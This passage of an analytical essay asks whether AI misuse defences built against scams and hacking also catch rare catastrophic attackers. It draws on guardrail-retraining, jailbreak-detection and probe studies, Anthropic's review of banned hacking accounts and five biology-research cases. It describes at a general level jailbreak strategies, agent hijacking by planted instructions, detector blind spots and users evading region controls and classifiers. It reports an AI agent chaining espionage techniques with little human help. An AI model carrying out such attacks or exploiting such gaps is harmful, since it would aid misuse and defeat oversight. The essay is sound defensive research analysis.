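The developer's categories may also omit the most important feature of a case. Guru and colleagues classified the activity of the 832 accounts using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The espionage group GTG-1002 got the highest possible risk score, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because an AI agent chained the techniques together with little human help, and the catalogue had no entry for that.

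Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has timed the remaining steps. It sells a guardrail, a small classifier that screens requests to other companies' chatbots and the chatbots' answers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor updated the guardrail between April and June 2026. The company learns about new kinds of harmful content mainly from customers, such as a bank that notices the guardrail letting through requests for help with gambling. These requests use ordinary language, so the guardrail can't recognize them by their form.

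Sangfor's security team needs about two hours to confirm a problem like this and prepare the evidence, including at least 30 examples. Over the next five hours or so, three language models write about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones are also about gambling, for instance discouraging it, so the guardrail must learn to recognise intent, not just topic. Software then spends about three hours checking the labels and choosing which conversations to keep, and training takes another six hours.

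The whole round takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the first result needs correcting. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each threat. They spent much of that time labelling examples by hand, which *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes as a major bottleneck throughout the history of abuse detection.

Before release, Sangfor tests the new version on the new threat and on earlier ones. It uses the F1 score, which falls both when a classifier misses harmful cases and when it wrongly flags harmless ones. Sangfor releases a version only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Sangfor's guardrail at the end of March caught 43% of harmful gambling requests and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. The retrained version caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. A version trained only on the examples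 that were difficult for the old one caught 90% and wrongly flagged 9%, so a poor choice of training examples can reduce the improvement.

Sangfor closed 14 of 15 new threats this way in two months. The exception was an attack in a language that the models wrote poorly, so the training examples were poor. Sangfor employees helped write the paper, and most of the tests on new threats used the company's own traffic. But the guardrail also scored between 92 and 97 on published attacks it had not trained on. The 16 hours do not include the time before anybody noticed the misuse, which could be the longest delay for a rare attacker.

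Some lessons lead to changes outside the classifier. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes more than a dozen reports of weaknesses that AISI sent the company while testing its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by retraining classifiers and to others by changing its products or how it enforced its rules. The two teams met roughly once a week. In a separate exercise, a US government centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. These times are probably close to the best case, because invited testers explain exactly what they did, so investigators do not have to reconstruct it.

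When a system learns quickly from its users, attackers can also teach it what they want. Sangfor keeps the human confirmation step partly to make such poisoning harder. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) is stricter because a new attack can start an investigation but never automatically changes the live rules. It also limits how many examples come from one source, so that a single busy attacker cannot dominate the sample. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead updates itself from public datasets and research papers, for example weekly or monthly, without human involvement. It evaluates datasets partly by their popularity, which an attacker could try to inflate.

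### The Rapid Response experiment

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study of this kind of learning. Attackers had broken some of the best defences against jailbreaks within hours of their release. The researchers tested how well a developer could recover after seeing one attack succeed, instead of trying to build a defence that would stop every attack.

They put the same input classifier in front of three target models, GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They then attacked the models with six jailbreak strategies, such as encoding a harmful request, hiding it inside another task, or leading up to it gradually over a conversation. For each strategy, they also prepared a variant that the defence would not see in training, to imitate an attacker who adapts after a fix.

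In the main test, the researchers gave the defence one successful example of each strategy. A language model summarised how the example worked, then wrote about 1,000 new attacks for each strategy, in the same style but with different harmful requests. The researchers retrained the classifier on these attacks and on harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

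Attacks with the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and attacks with the unseen variants succeeded less than 1/15 as often. If 240 of 1,000 attacks had succeeded at first, about 1 would now succeed with the same strategies and about 16 with the unseen variants.

Generated variants reduced the average attack success rate across both kinds of test from 12% with none to about 1.3% with the full set. A classifier that sees the same example repeatedly may learn accidental details, such as its topic or a particular phrase. When many examples share a strategy but ask for different things, the classifier may learn the strategy instead. Peng and colleagues also tried text-matching rules, which worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the unseen variants.

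The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries than the original. This result is weaker than it looks, because the harmless queries in training and testing both came from WildChat, which the original classifier had probably not been trained on. The unseen variants closely resembled the attacks in training, differing for example in the code they used, so the experiment provides little evidence about wholly new strategies.

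The experiment's most important assumption is that somebody can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it. This is often reasonable, because a developer can later run checks, including human review, that would take too long during a conversation. But the experiment begins with attacks that somebody has already recognised as successful, so it doesn't test whether they would be detected. If a user gets dangerous help by asking what look like ordinary research questions and nobody notices, the developer has no example from which to generate variants.

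Peng and colleagues are cautious about relying on their method to prevent catastrophic misuse. If a single answer can cause great harm, fixing the weakness afterwards may be too late. The method is better suited to cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs the model's help over a long period. Someone who needs months of help to build a weapon gives the model's developer more chances to respond than someone who needs one answer.

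Peng and colleagues also suggest that people may first use a jailbreak for something trivial, such as making a model repeat a swear word, and only later for something dangerous. This may be the best case for the inoculation argument. A developer that blocks the jailbreak at the trivial stage also blocks its dangerous use, even though swearing and weapons are unrelated. But this works only if jailbreaks circulate. A rare attacker who invents one, tells nobody and saves it for a dangerous request gives the developer no early warning. Peng and colleagues add that attackers who understand the response system might design attacks to exploit it.

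### Detectors that find new attacks

In the Rapid Response experiment, the researchers supplied the successful attacks. Later studies have looked at how a detector could find new attacks in its own traffic and learn from them.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a month of jailbreaks from 2023 and tested it on later ones without updating it. Over nine months, the share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining the detector weekly, with its own classifications as labels, reduced misses from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This needed no new human labels because jailbreaks changed slowly enough that most new ones resembled ones the detector already caught.

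The method fails against a completely new attack because the detector labels the attack harmless and is then retrained on that wrong label. To catch such attacks, Piet and colleagues tried extracting the jailbreak from the request and adding it to other requests known to be harmful. If the model answers those too, the jailbreak works. This test found some attacks that the retrained detector missed, but it missed more attacks overall than the detector did. They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

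AdaptiveGuard, which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AdaptiveGuard*, updates itself when a prompt looks unfamiliar. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers and measures how far this list is from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the new prompt's list of numbers, μ is the average for safe or unsafe prompts, and Σ describes how the numbers normally vary together. If the prompt's distance from both averages exceeds a threshold, AdaptiveGuard treats it as unfamiliar and learns from it. The best threshold was one that 99% of the training prompts fell below.

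The researchers tested the safeguard on 1,050 prompts that covered ten known types of jailbreak, and it flagged 95.5% of them as unfamiliar. For a typical attack type, it reached its best detection rate after two updates, each based on a single prompt, though the hardest type took 38 updates. Afterwards, it still had an F1 score of 85 on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts.

However, harmful requests do not always look unfamiliar. Ming and colleagues compared AdaptiveGuard with Sangfor's guardrail on six new threats, in the order Sangfor dealt with them. The figures are F1 scores.

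| New threat | What was new | Sangfor's guardrail in March | Sangfor's guardrail after the update for that threat | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | Form | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.6 |
| Misinformation about territory | Content | 21.6 | 99.0 | 18.8 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | Content | 61.0 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | Content | 52.4 | 98.6 | 86.4 |
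| Role-play | Form | 84.1 | 98.4 | 94.5 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | Form | 58.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

AdaptiveGuard did well when attackers disguised a request, but it never reacted to either kind of misinformation because the text looked normal. Sangfor's results suggest that updating a guardrail for one threat helps only a little with others. Five rounds of updates for other threats raised the guardrail's score on mathematical notation from 58 to 69, and the round for mathematical notation then raised it to 97.

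Leong takes a different approach and looks for changes in a deployed classifier's scores. The system compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a sample from normal use:

D = the largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_normal(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. Suppose 95% of normal scores are at or below 0.8, but only 70% of recent ones are. The gap at 0.8 is 0.25, and D is the largest gap at any x. If D passes a set threshold, the system raises an alarm.

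The system detected 86.8% of the changes in 800 simulations, after about 40 prompts on average when it compared 100 scores at a time. On more varied traffic, the false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high unless the developer recalibrated the system. The simulations switched abruptly from harmless prompts to 300 mostly harmful ones, but an attacker who sent a few dozen requests among millions would barely change the scores.

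Sangfor's search for new kinds of harm has a similar limit. Its software groups conversations that differ from the training data, but it sends a group to human reviewers only once it contains at least 30 conversations. Scammers easily produce that many, but a careful attacker might not. So premise 2 is well supported for misuse that is common enough to supply examples and recognisable as harmful. Misuse by a rare attacker may fail one or both of these conditions.

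### Requests, accounts and investigators

Nearly all of these experiments test whether a classifier can learn to recognize the content of harmful requests. This is the easiest kind of learning to measure, because researchers can collect examples and count errors. It is harder to measure how much harm these improvements prevent in real use. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards prevent harm, partly because developers release new models too quickly for safeguards to be easily tested under realistic conditions.

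Developers can also learn how people who misuse their models operate, such as how many accounts they use together and in what order they carry out tasks. These patterns can expose an operation even when each request looks harmless, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, whose operators split their attacks into small tasks. Anthropic has updated its classifiers in response to the study of 832 accounts and is developing ways to detect AI agents that carry out many steps of an attack on their own, according to Guru and colleagues. Lessons about behaviour could transfer to other misuse that involves similar automation, but they help less against somebody who asks a few questions from one account.

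Investigators also get better at judging cases. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill, which investigators often treat as a sign of danger, had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of a user's risk score, where 1 would be a perfect match. The number of techniques was an equally poor guide. The new risk score adds up the threat that the user poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

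The researchers added these parts instead of multiplying them, so that a zero in one would not hide the others. For example, a beginner experimenting with a coding tool might accidentally create malware that spreads by itself. Because the beginner means no harm, multiplying would give a risk of zero, but the sum would still flag the case for an investigator.

An investigator could apply the same reasoning to biology, with a biologist's help in judging what the model contributed. Investigators' skill is therefore a good candidate for transfer from minor to catastrophic misuse, though it is the hardest of the three kinds of learning to measure. But a small team cannot read millions of conversations, so even the best investigators need something else to flag the ones worth investigating.

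## Whether defences built on common misuse catch rare attackers

Developers learn mostly from scammers, propagandists and ordinary hackers. Premise 3 of the inoculation argument is that these lessons also help against a rare attacker. The dispute centres on this premise because a defence could keep improving against common misuse and still miss the one user who wants to kill thousands of people.

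### How an average hides rare failures

Transfer is the degree to which a defence learned from one kind of misuse also works against another kind. For a single update, a simple ratio expresses it:

transfer = change in the detection rate for rare attackers ÷ change in the detection rate for common misuse

A value of 1 means the update helps equally against both, 0 means it does nothing against rare attackers, and a negative value means it makes them harder to catch.

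Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build a detector and the cases it receives in use. Overfitting means fitting a defence so closely to known attacks that it does worse on new ones. A scam classifier given its first question about pathogens is under distribution shift even if it is not overfitted, so a poor score on unfamiliar attacks does not prove overfitting. An update that raises the score on familiar attacks but lowers it on unfamiliar ones is better evidence.

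In an invented example, a developer faces 100,000 common misuse attempts and 10 rare ones. An update raises the detection rate for common attempts from 90% to 99%. The table shows what happens if the rate for rare attempts rises from 30% to 33% or falls to 25%.

| | Before the update | After, if rare detection rises to 33% | After, if rare detection falls to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common attempts caught | 90,000 | 99,000 | 99,000 |
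| Rare attempts caught, on average | 3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Rare attempts missed, on average | 7 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Overall detection rate | 89.994% | 98.993% | 98.993% |

Transfer is one third if detection of rare attempts rises to 33% (3 ÷ 9), and about −0.6 if it falls to 25% (−5 ÷ 9). The overall detection rate is the same to three decimal places in both cases. It would be 99.000% if the update caught every rare attempt and 98.990% if it caught none.

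Reporting rare attempts separately would help less than it seems. If a developer's true detection rate were 30%, it would usually catch between one and five of 10 rare attempts, and that range is far too wide to reveal a change of a few percentage points. The developer also wouldn't know how many attempts it had missed.

The update might be worth making even if it lowers rare detection to 25%. It stops 9,000 more common attempts but misses, on average, 0.5 more rare ones, so it does net harm only if the average missed rare attempt causes more than 18,000 times the damage of the average missed common one. A successful mass-casualty attack would easily exceed that threshold, but many missed rare attempts would fail for other reasons, so the average is hard to estimate.

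### The base-rate problem

Rare attackers are also hard to find among harmless users. Suppose that 10 of 100 million conversations are dangerous, and that a classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 9 of the 10 dangerous conversations and wrongly flags about 100,000 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are true is the classifier's precision:

precision = p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

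Here p is the share of conversations that are dangerous, TPR is the detection rate and FPR is the false positive rate. The precision is about 0.009%, so about one alarm in 11,000 is true. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.000009%.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this problem to a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson argued that software for detecting network intrusions needs a very low false alarm rate to be effective. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector labels correctly, hides the problem. In one example, a classifier that never raised an alarm would be 99.99999% accurate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) adds that too many false alarms can lead staff to ignore the true ones.

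If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, 100,000 alarms take about 8,300 hours. A large company could manage that once a year, but if 100 million conversations is one day's traffic, it would need about 1,000 full-time reviewers.

Real detectors mostly do worse than the one in the example. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity, using four language models and twelve families of jailbreak. When the detectors were set to flag about 1% of real users' harmless prompts, ten times the rate in the example, none caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger detector, built by Reflection AI to catch hacking. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test sessions. At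 the same setting, it wrongly flagged 5.44% of the harmless test sessions, which were deliberately difficult, and 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. At the 0.56% rate, 100 million harmless sessions would produce 560,000 false alarms.

Developers often add a slower, more accurate check after a fast one. If a second classifier had the same error rates as the one in the example, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which a small team could handle. But conversations that fool one classifier are likely to fool another. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines a related problem, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email or web page to take control of someone else's AI agent. One detector in the study wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions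 but 39% of harmless sessions chosen to resemble attacks. With attacks in 2% of sessions, which is far more common than in the example, it raised 12 false alarms for every true one.

Experience with criminals does little to reduce false alarms. For that, a developer needs a good picture of harmless use, including the harmless questions that look most like dangerous ones. Tehabsim and colleagues set a detector called MTK to flag 5% of harmless prompts in a tidy collection of written instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, it flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. Using real users' prompts to set the threshold largely fixed this. A developer collects such prompts by running a service, and would do so even if nobody misused it.

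### Tests on unfamiliar attacks

The most direct way to measure transfer is to test a detector on attacks that differ from those it was trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included jailbreaks, openly harmful requests, hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, and harmless material such as office emails. Fomin trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it processed each prompt.

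In the ordinary test, Fomin trained a classifier on some prompts from every dataset and tested it on other prompts from the same datasets. In the stricter test, Fomin trained it on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The measure was AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

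For classifiers reading Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 in the stricter one. With three other models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points. When Fomin left a dataset out of training, accuracy on it fell from 97.9% to 96.7% in one case and from 94.5% to 69.1% in another.

A likely reason is that the classifiers learned where prompts came from as well as what made them dangerous. Some datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well by learning that anything resembling an office email is safe. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap, because removing the 14 clearest ones from one classifier barely changed its score. Seven standard methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts also failed to close the gap,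 and the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

A developer's own cases could create the same problem. If most of the scams it catches come from a few compounds that use the same languages and templates, a classifier may learn to recognise those templates and miss a fraudster who writes differently. A rare attacker whose questions read like a graduate student's would resemble the training data even less.

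An AUC of 0.912 is nonetheless well above guessing, so a good deal did transfer, but it is hard to predict where. The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of one dataset of attacks on agents without having been trained on any of it, while a classifier for the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The Llama classifier caught only 43% of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Fomin also did not test attackers who adapt to the classifier, so the results may overstate its performance.

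*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten publicly downloadable guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, most of which presented harmful requests as research or business tasks. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Guardrail | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
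|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Several hundred of the public prompts were harmless, so the two columns do not measure quite the same thing. The difference matters little for Qwen3Guard, since Young's totals imply that it caught roughly 90% of the harmful public prompts. The smaller drops in the last two rows are not very encouraging either, because those guardrails were mediocre on both sets and 11% of Granite-Guardian's responses answered the prompt instead of labelling it.

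Young suspects that some guardrails had seen the public prompts in training and overfitted to them. But the new prompts were also better disguised, and Young expected them to get past the guardrails. The drop therefore reflects both how unfamiliar and how difficult the new prompts were, and Young's test cannot separate the two effects. A skilled rare attacker would probably use prompts that are both unfamiliar and difficult to detect.

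Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on one collection of agent sessions and tested them on another. AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. When they trained the same kinds of detector on the second collection, AUC rose to between 0.74 and 0.996. Much of the best detector's success came from a few fixed phrases that appeared in nearly every attack in that collection and in none of the harmless sessions.

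One monitor did transfer. A general language model, instructed to check whether each of the agent's actions served the user's request, reached an AUC of 0.93 on the second collection without training on either. This counts against the inoculation argument, because the defence that worked best on unfamiliar attacks had not learned from the familiar ones. But Meta, which wrote the instructions, had tried them on the second collection, so the score may be too high. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, the monitor would still have raised about nine false alarms for every true one.

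More data, and more varied data, can reduce the problem. Reflection AI's detector kept improving as its training set grew to about a million labelled passages. Data from real use was harder for it than sessions the company had generated, and training on real examples helped it handle cases beyond the generated ones. The researchers also replayed attacks that an outside firm's software had used successfully against the company's model, and the share of all attempts that went unnoticed fell from 8.3% to 0.6%. However, that firm had also supplied some of the training data.

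This is good evidence that experience with hacking helps against more hacking. Even within hacking, though, the detector was trained on long agent sessions and did less well on isolated questions, where it caught 79% of harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise concludes that distribution shift remains difficult for detectors of hacking requests. Alfano and colleagues write that applying their method to biological weapons would require separate training data, policies and tests.

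### When learning one attack weakens another defence

None of these tests shows whether an update can make a detector worse at catching other attacks, as in the invented example where detection of rare attacks falls to 25%. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with MTK, a detector that judges a prompt by comparing the model's internal activity on that prompt with its activity on 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious.

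MTK was poor at catching attacks that add a string of characters to a harmful request. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with examples of these attacks and reset the threshold to keep the false positive rate near 5%. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. The table gives detection rates, with the control first in each cell.

| Model | Target attack: control → targeted update | Average of the other eleven families: control → targeted update |
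|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% → 71% | 56% → 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 79% → 73% |
| Mistral | 36% → 32% | 42% → 10% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% → 100% | 56% → 49% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the update fixed detection of the target attack but lowered detection of other attacks by about 6 or 7 points. On Llama-2, it improved detection of the target attack without lowering detection of others. On Mistral, it failed against the target attack and ruined detection of all the others. Updating a defence against one attack can therefore weaken it against others, and how much is hard to predict.

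The design makes a trade-off more likely than it would be in practice, because the researchers replaced existing examples instead of adding new ones and changed a third of one source at once. By contrast, updates to Sangfor's guardrail for other threats also helped a little against requests in mathematical notation.

Sangfor has a rule against releasing an update that does much worse on any earlier threat. This protects well against negative transfer, but only for threats the company can test. If it has no examples of a rare attacker's behaviour, an update could weaken its defence against that attacker and still pass every check. A developer can partly fill the gap by asking experts to write realistic examples, though these would be guesses about what a rare attacker does.

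### What 832 banned accounts revealed

Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking covers real attackers, whereas laboratory tests use collections of prompts. Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 observations of what these users did, covering 482 techniques. The median was 16 techniques per user.

Users' risk scores, which run from 0 to 100, had a correlation of only 0.27 with the number of techniques they used, so technique count accounts for about 7% of the variation in risk. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Several low-risk users used more techniques than GTG-1002, the espionage group with the top score, which used 30.

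The most common activities were also poor indicators of risk. Two thirds of the users had Claude help them write malware, and the highest- and lowest-risk users relied on the most common methods at similar rates. The best single sign of high risk was having Claude help them move between computers inside a network they had already entered. Only 54 users did this, and their average risk score was 56, compared with 47 for all users.

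Critics of the inoculation argument can cite this as support. A detector tuned to what most banned hackers do would flag malware and disguised files but miss the automation that distinguished GTG-1002.

But Anthropic discovered this by studying ordinary cases. It needed hundreds of them for comparison to learn that using 30 techniques was unremarkable and that moving through a network was a warning sign. The company then extended its detectors to the techniques associated with high scores. It also gave its most capable models safeguards that block some requests as they arrive, such as those for ransomware or help stealing large amounts of data.

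Both readings are fair, because one concerns automated detectors and the other concerns investigators. A detector trained only on common cases may learn the wrong signs, but investigators who study the same cases can notice and correct this. However, the correction came partly from GTG-1002, which Anthropic had already caught, and the study cannot show what undetected attackers look like. The risk score also reflects how concerning a case seemed, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

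The new warning signs may not last either. The share of users with a medium risk score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, partly because more low-skilled users were working inside networks they had broken into. Better detection may explain some of the rise. If the trend continues, behaviour that now distinguishes dangerous hackers will become common, and investigators will need other signs.

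### Firebreaks and rare sparks

A theory from physics gives a more general reason to worry about defences that adapt to common threats. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle imagine a forest on a square grid. Sparks land in some places more often than in others, and each one burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. A planner who knows where sparks usually land can leave gaps as firebreaks, to maximise the average number of trees left after a fire.

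Firebreaks take up space where trees could grow, so the planner puts most of them where sparks are common. They divide the forest there into small patches, so a fire does little damage. Where sparks are rare, the planner leaves large unbroken areas. As a result, most fires are small, but a few are enormous. If sparks unexpectedly begin to land evenly across the grid, larger fires become more likely than smaller ones.

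Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of the model exactly. In a two-dimensional forest, the best patch area s depends on the local probability of a spark, p, as follows:

s ∝ p^(−2/3)

To save the most trees on average, the planner should make the patches 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer. Each spark there burns 100 times as much forest, but sparks are so much rarer that the average loss for an equal area is a tenth as large.

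If sparks stand for attempts at misuse and firebreaks for staff time and classifiers, a developer that minimises its average number of misses will behave like the planner. It will concentrate on scams and leave large gaps around harms that hardly anyone attempts. Carlson and Doyle warn that their model does not realistically represent any specific system. One important difference from AI misuse is that sparks do not seek out the largest patch of trees. Attackers can look for the weakest defence, which makes the gaps more dangerous than they are in the model.

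Newman and colleagues replied that the occasional enormous fire is not an unavoidable result of good planning. It follows from treating every lost tree as equally important. They gave the planner a different measure of success, in which s is the share of the forest that burns:

u(s) = (1 − s)^α ÷ α

With α = 1, the planner minimises average losses. With α = −5, a fire that burns half the forest counts as about 45 times as bad as one that burns a tenth, instead of 5 times as bad, and losing everything is infinitely bad. In a simulated forest, this cautious planner's average yield was 88.8%, compared with 90.4% for the planner with α = 1, but disastrous fires became far rarer and total loss was impossible. The paper notes that caution could reduce the average yield more in other models.

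AI developers can learn from common misuse without leaving rare dangers uncovered, but gaps appear when they also allocate effort by the number of attempts. A company that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes would work on biological misuse even if it had caught almost no cases of it. That would be a deliberate choice, though, rather than a result of its work on scams carrying over.

### What rare attackers share with ordinary ones

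Supporters of the inoculation argument can reply that even rare attackers need an account, a way to pay and an internet connection, so a check designed for scammers might stop an attacker whose dangerous questions no classifier detects.

The reply matters because such checks can stop attackers that a classifier misses. In the invented example, updating the classifier reduced the average number of rare attempts missed from 7 to 6.7. If an account check also stopped one rare attacker in five, regardless of what the classifier caught, the average would fall further, to about 5.4. That reduction is more than four times as large as the one from the update.

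The study of 832 accounts gives the reply some support. Four fifths of the users worked through Claude Code, whatever their level of risk. GTG-1002 connected Claude Code to security-testing tools that anyone can obtain. Defenders can learn to recognise common tools from any hacker who uses them. There is less evidence about account and payment checks, because neither Guru and colleagues nor the detector studies measured whether checks developed against fraud also stop rare attackers.

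Whether these defences catch a rare attacker depends largely on how the attacker works. Account checks are good at spotting signs of large or repeated operations, such as batches of new accounts, a payment card used on several of them, or a banned user who returns. A scam network shows these signs because it needs many accounts and keeps losing them, and a state-backed hacking group may show them too. Somebody who opens one account under their own name, pays with their own card and asks a few careful questions shows none of them. Attackers with stolen access keys avoid the checks.

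The case for premise 3 is therefore strongest for rare attackers who need the model's help over a long, automated operation, where lessons from ordinary hackers have already improved Anthropic's detectors. It is weakest for attackers who need only a few answers, since none of these studies shows that defenders' experience with fraud or hacking makes a would-be maker of biological weapons easier to catch.

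## Five biological research cases as a test of the argument

Anthropic's September 2026 report provides the closest public test of transfer. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knows of no other company in any industry that had published such evidence about its own services. All the users got around controls meant to block access to Claude from certain countries. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. The cases can therefore show whether its defences reach skilled, secretive people doing dangerous research, but not whether those defences would stop an attacker.

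### The five cases

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks or months. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. That worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application.

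Investigators linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and told governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days and developing the platform under new identities within weeks, and its customers could still reach Claude through intermediaries. The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' models that were less likely to refuse, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. The chikungunya research continued, and although safeguards had stopped the grant application, Claude later helped edit the project's written results.

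In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Related viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but they do not yet spread efficiently between people. Because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The plan was at a very early stage, though the research group probably had samples of the virus. The classifiers reduced the help the researcher got from Claude but did not end it, and they would have reduced it less if the weakest models had been better at biology.

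In the third case, a user had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. It was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, evade the immune system. The classifier allowed this because the proposal was explicitly about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Investigators found that the operator logged in through the same proxies, which hide a user's location, as an account farm Anthropic had already banned.

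The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of venom components and software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding new painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the components act on targets involved in paralysis. The other researcher redesigned a range of toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports. The classifier did little to hinder either project. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

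### Why the users were banned and how Anthropic found them

The reason for a ban can differ from the way a company discovers a user, and Anthropic does not always give both.

| Research | What the biology classifier did | Stated ground for the ban | How Anthropic found the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | Blocked the grant application | None specific to this case | The block led to an investigation |
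| Bird flu | Kept the user on the weakest models | None specific to this case | Not stated |
| Orthopoxviruses | Let the work through | None specific to this case | Not stated |
| Venoms | Let most of the work through | Evading region restrictions | Not stated |
| Toxin redesign | Let most of the work through | Breaking the region policy | Not stated |

In the last three rows, account checks may have found what the classifier missed. But investigators could also have noticed the toxin research some other way and then used the region policy because the violation was simple to prove. Even the link to the banned account farm may have emerged only after Anthropic was already looking at the reseller.

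Of the five cases, only the chikungunya case has a stated means of discovery, which began with the biology classifier. Anthropic says it strengthened its biology safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer be sure that its newer models were too weak to help a skilled user. It does not attribute the change to misuse it had already caught. The case is therefore better evidence for preparing in advance, as Toner recommends, than for learning from scams and hacking.

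The best evidence that defences against minor misuse also help against catastrophic misuse comes from the market in resold access. The operators of the fake dating apps also reached Claude through resellers and proxies, and Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often disrupt accounts on those networks. Chinese AI companies that wanted to copy Claude's abilities used similar services, which open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. A developer that learns to recognise these networks because scammers use them can also close a virologist's account on one without understanding the research.

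This kind of transfer has limits. Banning a reseller removes one supplier, but its customers can look for another. The region policy did not come from dealing with minor misuse, even if experience with scammers makes it easier to enforce. If the same toxin research had come from a university in a country that Anthropic serves, the classifier would still have let most of it through, and the region policy would not have applied. A rare attacker who lives in such a country and opens an account in their own name would have the same advantage.

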